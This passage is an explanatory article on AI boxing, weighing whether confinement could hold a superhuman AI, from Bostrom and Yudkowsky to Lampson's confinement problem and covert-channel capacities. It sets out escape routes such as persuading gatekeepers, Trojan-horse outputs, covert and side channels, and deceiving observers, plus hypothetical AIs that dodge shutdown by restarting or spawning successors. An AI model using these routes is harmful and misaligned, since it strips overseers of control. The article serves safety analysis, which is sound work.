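# Can a Superhuman AI Be Confined by Restricting Its Environment?

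## What does it mean to restrict an AI's environment, and what is in dispute?

AI boxing means limiting an AI system's contact with the world by restricting its inputs, outputs, tools and network access. Researchers also call it containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. Boxing appeals partly because it seems to require no knowledge of the system's goals, as long as the system cannot reach anything it might damage. Researchers disagree about whether this remains true when the system is a far better strategist than the people who built the box.

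In a simple case of confinement, a language model runs on one computer in a locked room. The computer has an air gap, meaning it has no network connection. A single operator types questions and reads the answers on a screen. Because the model may only answer questions, it is called an oracle. The operator is its gatekeeper, a person who talks with a boxed AI and has the power to release it or to act on its advice. The model runs in a sandbox, a software environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. The designers may add a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the programs inside it from the real machine and its other users.

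A channel is any path, intended or not, by which what happens inside the box can affect the outside or convey information to it. The screen is a channel, and so are the heat of the casing and the sound of the fan. An affordance is an action available to the agent in its situation. This model has one obvious affordance, choosing the words on the screen. A trusted component is any part of the system, inside or outside the box, that must work correctly for the box to confine the agent. In the locked room, these include the sandbox software, the processor, the door and the operator.

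Babcock and colleagues point out that disconnecting a system from the network, known as an air gap, does not by itself protect the tests researchers run on it, the programs that monitor it, or the hardware, which the system might alter in lasting ways. The system could falsify its own safety test without sending any data outside.

### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it wants

The usual classification of boxing among methods of AI control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party, such as a house buyer's broker, acts for another but has its own interests and knows things the other does not. Developers of a very capable AI face a version of this problem with the AI as the agent. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging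 Technologies (IEET), Bostrom divides the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Boxing is a form of capability control. In Bostrom's view, developers must have at least one of the two in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they may be unable to impose anything on it.

Boxing is one of four kinds of capability control, and it has a physical and an informational side. Physical containment removes robot arms, radio links and other means of acting on the world. Informational containment restricts what flows in and out. In the extreme case, the AI receives typed questions and replies only "yes" or "no". The other three kinds are incentive methods, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating; stunting, which limits its hardware speed, memory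 or data; and tripwires, which shut the project down when a detector registers an attempted breach or an unexpected ability. Danaher notes that stunting a system by limiting the kind of data it can process seems to overlap slightly with informational containment. Tripwires depend on boxing, because a system with full control of its hardware might remove them. Babcock and colleagues argue that a container with internal walls could keep the system from disabling the tripwires or even learning what they are.

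Most of this literature treats boxing and motivation selection as complementary. Babcock and colleagues say that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to test systems while developers work on value learning (programming an AI to learn what people value and to further it) and corrigibility (programming it to help its makers correct it, or at least not to resist them). An AI with both properties would not need a box, but from experience with software, they doubt that anyone will achieve both on the first try.

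### A short history of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), an American writer on AI risk, presented the dispute in a short dialogue that later authors often return to. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single line to the programmers, who would let the AI out only if convinced it was safe. The other replies that the strength of the hardware does not matter because "Humans are not secure". This speaker argues that if a mind thinks faster and better than a person, it will make its human gatekeeper want to release it. Yudkowsky then played the AI in two text-chat games, in March and July 2002, against people playing the gatekeeper.

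In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers create advanced AI inside simulated worlds and watch it there before giving it any access to the real one. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he presented this as the safest route, provided the simulation contained no "red pills", his term (from the film *The Matrix*) for anything inside the world that opens a way out. By 2010 he had concluded that a perfectly leakproof world could not be achieved, though he still thought an imperfect one was worth building for the early stages.

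Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, recast the philosopher's problem as one for computer science. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He also ranked forms of communication by how much information they let through and looked for questions that would be safe to ask. Around the same time, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues examined the oracle as a design in its own right in *Thinking inside the box* and reviewed methods for controlling one. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

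After Bostrom's book, the subject moved towards engineering. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy published a survey of the containment problem in 2016 and fuller guidelines a year later. The guidelines include a threat model (an account of what the adversary may want and be able to do) and light, medium and heavy grades of containment. They saw encouraging progress on the human side of the problem, but judged that "essentially no work" existed on keeping a system from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. They were preparing for systems that might be decades away, but the sandbox escapes of 2026 have made containment a practical matter.

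### Three ways for a box to fail

A box can leak for technical reasons, when information or influence passes along a path that the designers did not intend or did not know about. A program inside can send information out by a path never meant for communication, which computer scientists call a covert channel. They call it a side channel when an unintended leak, such as timing or power use, lets an observer learn what a computation is doing. In the locked room, a flaw in the sandbox might let the model alter the computer's permanent software, so that something of it remains when the staff later reuse the machine.

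A person can also open the box, for example by connecting a network cable, even if all the software works as designed. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, list inducements a system might offer: wealth and power for its liberator, cures for all diseases, or protection from a catastrophe that only it can prevent. The person need not be the official gatekeeper. Yudkowsky mentions that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a phone if security were lax.

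The remaining possibility is that an intended output does the harm, without any leak or release. The operator asks for the design of a useful device, the model supplies one, and the operator builds it without understanding everything it does. Yudkowsky distinguished this from release in his rules for later games. A gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use it to get loose. He suggested a variant in which a third party reads the conversation and decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a "Trojan Horse gift". Harm of this kind can also come slowly and without any trick. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists the danger that people become dependent on the oracle, alongside traps and social engineering (manipulating people into breaching security).

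Remedies for one kind of failure often do nothing for another. Flawless isolation software doesn't stop an operator from plugging in a network cable. Requiring two people to agree to any release makes persuasion harder, but doesn't protect against a harmful blueprint that both of them admire. Limiting the AI to "yes" and "no" answers helps with both problems, but makes it much less useful and does nothing about a flaw in the processor. Evidence about one kind of failure is just as limited, since a game about persuasion doesn't show whether sandbox software is secure, and a sandbox's surviving years of attack doesn't show whether its operators are reliable.

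### The two positions

Pessimists hold that designers can block only the escape routes they think of, and that a much better strategist will think of others. Bostrom gives the example of a processor that could generate radio waves merely by moving charge around inside itself, so a room without a network cable may still need a metal enclosure to block them. Danaher asks how many of his readers had thought of this before someone pointed it out. Restricting information is similarly difficult, since a strong reasoner might infer a great deal about the outside world from data that look narrow and harmless. The designers also cannot remove people, because a system that nobody consults is useless, and any contact with a person breaks the isolation. Babcock and colleagues report that Vernor Vinge, one of the earliest writers on machine superintelligence, called confinement "intrinsically impractical"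 in the long run. On this view, boxing may even do harm by giving developers a false sense of security.

Optimists reply that intelligence does not by itself create affordances, the means to act. Knowing how to use a network connection does not supply one, and people decide in advance what a confined model can access. Yampolskiy's proposals apply this to speech, on the reasoning that if the channel is narrow enough, even a superintelligent system could not send a message complex enough to trick its operator. *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes two writers with simpler replies. The science writer Brian Clegg, in a review of the book, thought that Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, called control an engineering problem that people would keep solving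 by correcting mistakes as they appeared. Both replies work only if the operators notice the trouble in time and still want to act, and a skilled deceiver would try to prevent that. The argument from affordances does not depend on this condition, and it is the more serious challenge to the pessimists.

The disagreement depends partly on a factual question about how many usable escape routes the environment contains. If the environment's structure fixes that number, an AI that grows more intelligent will soon have no new routes to find, but if there are many routes that people have not noticed, it may find more of them with each gain in intelligence.

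### What "withstand" can mean

The two camps also misunderstand each other, because people may apply different standards when they ask whether a box would withstand a superhuman AI. The strictest standard requires certainty that the box will hold. The natural tool for this is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification. Such a proof covers only what is in the specification, so a proof about the sandbox software does not cover the operator's behavior.

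A weaker standard is that the box holds with high probability. Babcock and colleagues accept the common saying that perfect security is impossible, but add that it is important to get very close against a superhuman opponent. They propose defence in depth, which uses several barriers so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts, for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in ten thousand. But if both rely on one trusted component, such as an operator or a processor, a fault in that component can defeat both, and the second barrier adds little.

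The probability that a box fails must also be stated for a given period. If a box has a chance *p* of failing on any one day, and the days are independent, it survives *n* days with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, its chance of surviving is about 69 per cent for a year and about 37 per cent for a thousand days. Assuming independence is generous to the box, since a strategic AI would wait for the day when the box was weakest.

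The most modest standard is therefore that the box holds for a limited time, long enough to test a system or get some useful work from it. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol "might delay" the harmful effects. Grace compares capability control to slowing down AI research, in that it helps while people look for something better, although a less careful developer may meanwhile build an AI without constraints. Bostrom has denied that even temporary confinement would work for a superintelligence. *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), a press report reposted by Hot Air, quotes him as saying that nobody can expect to keep such a genie bottled up forever, "or even for a short time".

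Much also depends on how superior the system is. Strategic superiority means being much better than one's opponents at planning, predicting their behavior and choosing when to act, and it comes in degrees. Chalmers called a system above the human level AI+ and one far above it AI++. In *The Singularity*, his later reply to critics, he reserves "superintelligence" for "intelligence of far greater than human levels". A system can also be superior in one field without being superior in others. Deep Blue, the chess computer, was no match for people at anything but chess.

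A system somewhat better than the best human experts would probably look for the same kinds of weakness they do, and find more of them sooner. The history of human attackers is then a fair guide, and fixing the known kinds of flaw gives real protection. For a system vastly better than any expert, that history mainly sets a lower limit on what could go wrong. Babcock and colleagues make roughly this distinction. They think it is probably feasible to find and fix all the flaws that a human could find, but see no reason to believe that any existing sandbox would contain a smarter-than-human intelligence. A developer who wants to test a system slightly above human level for a week can accept everything Bostrom says about superintelligence and still have good reason to confine the system.

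## Why expect a smarter system to find routes out that nobody foresaw?

The pessimists' argument does not depend on naming an escape route. It starts from how people build boxes:

1. Designers build a boundary from their own model of the world. They close the channels and remove the affordances that they know about.
2. Their model omits some channels that really exist.
3. A stronger optimizer, meaning a system that is better at searching for actions that achieve its goal, considers more possibilities than the designers did.
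4. The designers must close every usable route, but the system needs only one that they left open.

If all four premises hold, a strong enough system with a reason to leave will probably get out by a route that its designers could not have named. The argument also assumes that a program inside the box can use at least one of the omitted channels and can find this out, though these assumptions often go unstated. Most of the material comes from Yudkowsky, who developed it over fourteen years in a parable, several encyclopedia pages and a list of reasons to expect disaster.

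### Learning a great deal from very little

The parable *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a humanity with an average IQ of 140 in the position of a confined AI. One day, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and astronomers realize that the changes form a binary code. The signal stops after 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. Ten years later a second instalment arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favor one of the two leading theories, that the data depict objects in five-dimensional space. After a few more instalments, scientists can predict what the next will look like.

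Much later, people conclude that the senders are rather stupid beings whose computers run our universe as a simulation. They work out how to persuade the senders to give them network access, then start building machines in the senders' world before anyone there suspects them. The time from the first conversation to the end is three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity.

Yudkowsky argues that people, Einstein included, use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. He concedes that, on average, each additional bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. But twenty bits could still single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones, so this limit should not much reassure someone building a box. He also concedes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.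 Half a megabyte of physics data might reveal the laws that govern a processor without revealing which version of the sandbox software is running or whether the server room is locked.

In the parable, the people learn and plan for ages without affecting anything outside, and their escape begins only when the senders teach them to reply. They even decide against looking for bugs in the simulation, because a mistake might shut it down. The parable makes a good case that restricting inputs will not keep a strong reasoner ignorant, but a weaker case that such a reasoner could get out unaided, since the senders open the channel themselves.

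Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that a sufficiently powerful system with any "medium-bandwidth" channel of influence would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming capabilities. He thinks producing outputs that people look at would probably be enough, especially if the system had been trained on terabytes of internet text. He argues that people cannot foresee all of a powerful AI's options because it "searches parts of the option space we don't". He concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems.

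### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Someone can predict that a system will escape without knowing how, much as people predict that a stronger chess player will win without knowing which moves they will make. *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky's article for Arbital, an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. The weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, because it chooses moves that tend to win. If one line of attack fails, it can choose another that leads to a win.

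An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. Yudkowsky describes a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but who knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The problem is worse when the agent knows facts that its opponents lack. An eleventh-century builder who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on physics unknown at the time. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky applies the same example to the human mind, which people understand poorly. He expects a superintelligence to defeat its operators in that domain by methods they would not understand even if they saw them.

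Chess is an imperfect comparison because people can predict the winner from a large record of games played under fixed rules, and no such record exists for confined superhuman systems. A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten points in every eleven games, and past results show roughly how far to trust that figure. Chess also gives both sides equal forces, whereas a designer who limits the actions available to an AI makes it play without some of its pieces.

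Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as one of several impossibility results about AI and relates it to Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, no general procedure can decide whether any given program will show a particular non-trivial behavior. But the theorem applies to simple programs as well as superhuman ones, and people can still prove things about individual programs.

### Why closing one route may open the next

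Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect that designers who close each route as they discover it would never finish. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and organizes files. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it considers researching a new one. After later patches, it plans to use a separate machine to administer the drug, then paid human helpers, then an advertising campaign.

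Suppose the programmers replace the goal U₁ with U₂ = U₁ + P₁, where P₁ is a penalty on the bad option X₁. The system then seems to behave well. When it becomes capable enough to consider new options, the best one under U₂ is some X₂ that closely resembles X₁ but narrowly avoids the penalty. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives an example closer to containment, in which an AI that must not prevent its own shutdown arranges to restart afterwards. When the designers penalize restarting, it builds another agent to continue its work.

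A smarter system finds unforeseen routes out only under certain conditions. It must choose actions for their consequences, so that whatever made a blocked option attractive also makes similar options attractive. The domain must also be too complicated for anyone to list all those options. In tic-tac-toe, if a player must avoid the center, one can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Arbital's remaining condition is that the programmers cannot define exactly what they value. This matters less for confinement, since "no data may leave this machine" is much easier to state than "make people happy", but it is still difficult to state the rule so that it covers every physical effect of running the machine.

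Arbital suggests whitelisting, which lets the system act only within categories that people have approved. A well-designed box already works this way, but an approved action can have effects that nobody considered, such as the heat or radio waves that a permitted calculation produces. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead explores patches general enough to cover more than the behavior that prompted them.

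Paul, a commenter on the Arbital page, objected that reasonable designers would not build an AI to maximize a stated goal with a list of exceptions, because that approach looks hopeless. The reply was that other designs would probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options too. For boxing, this means the argument applies mainly to systems that search for ways to bring about an outcome, since other systems have no particular reason to look for the next gap.

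### Circuits that used physics their designers ignored

Two experiments in electronics are the best-known evidence that a search can find physical channels missing from its designers' model. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a chip whose cells and connections can be rearranged by software. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only 100 cells in one corner of the chip, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought this was impossible because a signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones take a tenth of a millisecond or more to repeat.

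Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which copies, recombines and randomly alters the better candidates in a population. He began with 50 random circuits, none of which could do the task. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The best circuit was working perfectly by about generation 4,100. Thompson ended the run after 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 trials.

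Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He thought they probably affected their neighbors through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally avoid arrangements in which the cells act as anything other than logic gates, as the chip's designers intended, but the genetic algorithm was free to use them.

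*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Ten of 20 runs succeeded, though some of the working oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an antenna. Layzell had to reward strong output, even if it was only noise, because otherwise the search could not get started. The radio signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

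These results support the premise that engineers' models omit physical effects that a circuit can use. They also show that finding such effects does not require intelligence. Arbital notes that even a system less competent than people overall can surprise them by searching where they do not.

However, these conditions were very different from those a confined AI would face. Both searches ran many trials on real hardware and received a score after each one. Thompson's earlier experiments scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed because the search needed credit for tiny improvements. No configuration could damage his chip, so failed trials did no harm. Nobody was trying to contain the circuits either, and the evolved radio received signals without sending any past a barrier.

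The circuits also depended on the particular hardware they evolved on. When Thompson loaded his best circuit onto another part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 per cent, and he ran another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. Replacing Layzell's transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate at all. An AI that planned an escape purely by reasoning would have the same difficulty, since it might infer from general physics that such effects exist, but not how strong they are in its own machine.

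Bird and Layzell argue that a device can develop a new sensor only if it operates in the physical world, has parts without fixed functions, and has parts that respond to many kinds of stimulus. They knew of only one earlier example, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. According to *Metasensor* (2024), work on sensor evolution still often amounts to choosing from the designer's own library. An ordinary processor offers less freedom than Layzell's board because engineers design its parts to keep a fixed digital function. But programs can still use timing and other physical effects as covert channels.

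### How well the premises hold

Designers work from their own model of the world, but they do not have to foresee every route out. A properly built metal enclosure blocks radio waves no matter what produces them. To get a radio signal through, an AI would have to exploit an error in well-tested physics or, much more plausibly, a mistake in how people built the enclosure.

The evolved circuits make it credible that the model omits real channels, but many such channels would be useless for escape. A faint vibration, for example, carries no information out if no person or instrument outside detects it. Arbital accepts that greater intelligence gives no advantage in a narrow enough domain. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. It adds that every game and computer is part of the much more complicated real world, where a player might bribe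 a bystander. This is true, but it does not show how many routes lead out of a particular computer.

Suppose the designers have missed *N* usable routes, and the system finds each with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If *q* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent for ten routes and 95 per cent for 300. If *q* rises to 50 per cent, the chance for ten routes is 99.9 per cent. Greater intelligence raises *q*, so even a few missed routes become dangerous. But if *N* is zero, the chance is zero whatever the value of *q*. The argument gives good reasons to expect a high *q*, but weaker reasons to expect that *N* is above zero. Its defenders could add that intelligence may also increase *N*, because an agent that understands more physics or psychology can use channels that are useless to others.

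When planning, a smarter system can plausibly consider more possible routes out than a person can, though it may be unable to test them. But before they run the system, the designers can spend months hiring people to attack the box and using weaker AI systems to look for flaws.

When a box has several barriers, one route is enough only if it gets past all of them. If some barriers have alarms, the system must also avoid setting them off. It has to get every step right, because the people watching need to catch only one mistake. The system regains the advantage if it can work out the whole plan in advance.

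### What critics say, and how defenders reply

One objection is that the evolved circuits came from repeated trials with feedback, whereas a boxed AI may never learn whether a signal reached anyone, and a failed attempt could alert its operators. Defenders of the argument reply that a strong reasoner needs fewer trials because it can work out more in advance, as the people in *That Alien Message* do. They add that developers have already given AI systems much of the information that careful operators would withhold, by training them on internet text that covers processors, sandbox software and human psychology.

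This reply is stronger for software than for hardware. A flaw in a widely used program is the same in every copy, so a system might find it by studying the code, but stray electrical effects vary even across one chip. Withholding feedback also limits how operators can use the system, because they give it feedback whenever they ask a follow-up question or act on its advice in a way it can observe.

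*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, complains that writers on AI risk often assert that an AI would win without describing specific scenarios. Writing for MIRI, Yudkowsky describes one in which an AI with internet access gets someone to help it make nanotechnology. He presents it as a lower bound because he thinks a superintelligence would find something better. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He says they have raised this objection less often since Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 made great progress on the problem.

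AlphaFold 2 is a good reason not to assume that a problem is too hard for any machine. But it learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured, and a box could withhold that sort of data. A box could also withhold the internet access that Yudkowsky's scenario assumes. A developer could reasonably conclude that the chance of an unforeseen route is too large to ignore, but could not tell from the scenario or the comparison with chess whether it is 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

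The argument also risks being unfalsifiable. Its defenders can count a failed box as confirmation and explain a successful one by saying that the AI was too weak or was waiting. *AGI Ruin* is open to this criticism because Yudkowsky holds that many problems of superintelligence will not appear at safe levels of capability, and that a strategically aware system could deceive anyone who judges it by its behavior. Defenders can fairly answer that a skilled deceiver would behave well under observation, even though this makes the claim hard to test.

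Developers can also test the argument on weaker systems. If the argument is right, increasingly capable systems in the same environment should find escape routes that its builders had not listed, and after each repair they should tend to find close variants of the old route. If they stop finding new routes, this would be evidence that the environment contains few. Such tests would still leave doubt about whether the environment could confine a system vastly better than any expert, and if that system escaped, developers might have no chance to try again.

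## Can a program be stopped from sending information out?

Computer scientists were studying how confined programs can leak information long before there was any AI to confine. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the subject its name. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, asked how to run an arbitrary program so that it could pass information only to the person who called it, whatever its author had written into it. He was thinking about ordinary commercial software, but a box for an AI must provide something close to this.

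### The untrusted service

Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service. For example, a firm might run a stranger's payroll program on its salary records. Ordinary access controls can keep the program away from files the firm has not handed over, but the program may still do its job badly or pass the salary records to its owner. Wrong results would give the firm evidence of bad work, but it would usually have no sign of a leak.

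Lampson listed seven possible leaks. In the simplest, the service stores the data and returns it the next time its owner calls it. It could also write to a file that its owner can read, or send a message to a program that its owner controls. The bill for the service can carry a few bits or tens of bits, even if the customer restricts its form. Some systems lock a file while a program is using it, so the service can signal to another program by locking and unlocking files. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which other programs can detect as a change in speed.

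He sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the service can write to and an outside program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels include the load on the system. Later writers often use "covert" more broadly, to include the hidden use of storage, and call signals like the change in speed "timing channels". Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than what happens.

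Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks*, explain that a program using a covert channel produces its signal deliberately, whereas a side channel needs no sender. A boxed AI could leak information through a side channel, or use one to learn secrets from other programs on the same hardware, as the processor flaw Spectre allowed ordinary software to do.

### Lampson's rules, and the replies to them

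Lampson began by requiring that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. If it also makes no calls to other programs, it is totally isolated and cannot leak information. He thought total isolation quite impractical, because even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor requires calling the supervisor, the core of the operating system.

Lampson's second rule, transitivity, allows a confined program to call other programs only if those programs are also confined or are trusted not to leak. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. In AI boxing terms, the supervisor is a trusted component, and Lampson warned that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write.

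The remaining channels require masking, in which the caller decides everything the program feeds into them. If the caller works out the bill in advance from a published price list, the service cannot hide a message in it. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, which the seller may refuse but not alter. Under the last rule, enforcement, the supervisor makes the program's real behavior match what the caller specified. It might slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity, so that observers learn nothing from the load on the system. Enforcement can take a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also suggested a less demanding option for callers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

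Lampson's analysis offers support to both sides of the boxing dispute. He called the number of possible leaks through a supervisor "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and argued that programmers could list them and block each one. But he also doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In arguing that confinement is possible, he treats his own examples as a complete list, but masking doesn't protect against a channel that nobody has noticed.

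His problem is also narrower than boxing an AI, because he deliberately left open the path to the customer, who is paying for an answer. If the AI is the service and its operator is the customer, a perfect solution would still let the AI tell the operator anything. The operator cannot mask that channel either, because someone who could specify the answers in advance would not need to ask.

In a 1975 comment on the problem, Steven Lipner argued that rules already used for classified documents could close the storage channels. One of them, the high-water-mark rule, gives every new file the classification of the most secret file that its creator has read. In *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Saltzer (1975) replied that this rule can introduce a new channel while closing others. If an outside program can detect a new file's classification or its effects, a confined program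 can send a signal by choosing which files to read. The rule can therefore create a leak itself, whereas the patches in the previous section failed because a system searched for ways around them.

Lipner was less hopeful about covert channels. According to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), he wrote that closing them seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

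### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition that does not depend on a list of leaks. According to a summary by SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees.

Suppose a boxed program, H, shares a disk with an outside program, L, and L can check how many blocks of the disk are free. At first there are 100. If H saves a ten-block file, L sees 90, so H can send one bit by saving the file or not saving it. The designers then divide the disk into two halves of 50 blocks and show L only its own half. L now sees 50 no matter how many files H saves, so H can no longer use the free-block count to send L information.

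Let *w* be a sequence of actions by the two programs, and let *w*′ be the same sequence with all of H's actions deleted. H is noninterfering with L if, for every *w*, L receives the same outputs after *w* as after *w*′. The condition applies in only one direction, so L may still send data to H.

This is a much stronger requirement than blocking seven known leaks, because it rules out every route in the model of the system. But the model may leave routes out, and a proof of isolation based on it doesn't cover those. If the model has no clock, the divided disk passes the test even though L might time its own disk requests and find that they take longer when H is busy. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, distinguishes the model, which describes the system, from the policy, which defines its security requirements. An AI that satisfied the condition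 completely could not answer questions, so a useful box must make an exception for the answers.

### Why shared machines leak

The developers of Multics, an early operating system that many people used at once, ran into these difficulties in practice. According to Multicians, a website about the system, a timing channel exists whenever two programs share a resource and one may have to wait because of what the other does, since the waiting program can observe the delay. One developer demonstrated such a channel in the way Multics moved data between disk and memory, and it was about as fast as email for short messages.

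To close the channel through the processor, Multics would have had to give each security level fixed time slots and leave the processor idle when a higher level did not need its slot. If two programs each own half the slots and the boxed one needs only a fifth of its share, the processor sits idle 40 per cent of the time. People share computers to use that spare time, but sharing it creates the channel. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Fixing every bug in that software may therefore leave its covert channels intact.

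Lipner's penalty was serious in 1975, when many users had to share one expensive computer. A developer who gives a boxed AI its own machine, with no other programs on it, removes all the channels that depend on sharing with outsiders. This costs money, but it is simple, and nobody has to list the channels first. The machine's physical effects, such as heat, light, sound and power use, remain as channels.

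### How much a channel can carry

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information over it with as few errors as desired, using the best possible code. If the sender transmits *r* bits per second and noise flips each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the capacity is

*C* = *r* × [1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)].

With no errors, the capacity is *r*. It reaches zero only when *p* is exactly one half, because the receiver could then do just as well by guessing. If noise flips 45% of the bits, a sender transmitting 100 bits per second can still convey about 0.7 bits per second reliably. Lampson made the same point about system load in 1973. A program can get its message through with a suitable code however small its effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero.

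*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this for a covert channel between two graphics processors (the chips that run most large AI models) in the same server. At 50 bits per second, 0.5 per cent of the bits arrived wrong, and at 100 bits per second about 9 per cent did. The formula gives capacities of about 48 and 56 bits per second, so doubling the speed raises the capacity by only about a sixth.

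Delays also reduce how fast a program can send information out. If every request to the operating system takes ten times as long, a program that signals through those requests needs ten times as long to send each bit. Some systems let administrators lengthen every request by a chosen amount, so they can make the rate as low as they like. This also slows legitimate programs, and a program with enough time can still send its full message.

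Noise from other activity on a processor protected cloud computing from covert channels less than some researchers had assumed. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, and several customers' machines may run on the same processor. In *Hello from the Other Side*, Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017) built a covert channel between two such machines on Amazon's cloud that carried more than 45 kilobytes (360,000 bits) per second. This was about a thousand times faster than earlier covert channels on the same cloud, and it worked without errors even when other activity on the system was very high. The researchers could not simply apply standard error-correcting codes, so they adapted techniques from wireless networks. The channel was reliable enough to carry an ordinary remote-login session between the two machines.

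Channels out of air-gapped computers are usually much slower. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compares nine physical channels that researchers have demonstrated, most of them from such computers. The slowest carried between 1 and 8 bits per hour, and the fastest carried 1,000 bits per second. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026) mentions an earlier channel that reached 4,000 bits per second. Researchers obtained these figures in their own experiments, and Park and colleagues note that distance and speed limit such attacks in real situations. The figures do not show how fast a channel could be, and a superhuman system might exceed them. It would still need some part of the machine that can change quickly enough and a receiver that can follow the changes.

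### How long a leak would take

The US Department of Defense set limits on tolerable leaks in its 1985 standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes any rate above 100 bits per second as high. The stated reason is that many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it. Rates below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because such channels were often built deeply into the design and expensive to remove. The guideline also recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

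These thresholds suited the computers of the time, but they do not account for what an adversary could do with the information. A channel running at 1 bit per second carries 86,400 bits a day, or roughly 1,800 words of plain text. For an AI, it is more useful to ask how long a particular message would take to send. A message of *B* bytes takes 8*B*/*r* seconds at *r* bits per second. The table gives this time for a 256-bit cryptographic key, a megabyte (a million bytes, enough for a long book or a substantial program) and a terabyte (a million megabytes). A terabyte could hold an AI model with a trillion weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stored at one byte each.

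| Rate | 256-bit key | 1 megabyte | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
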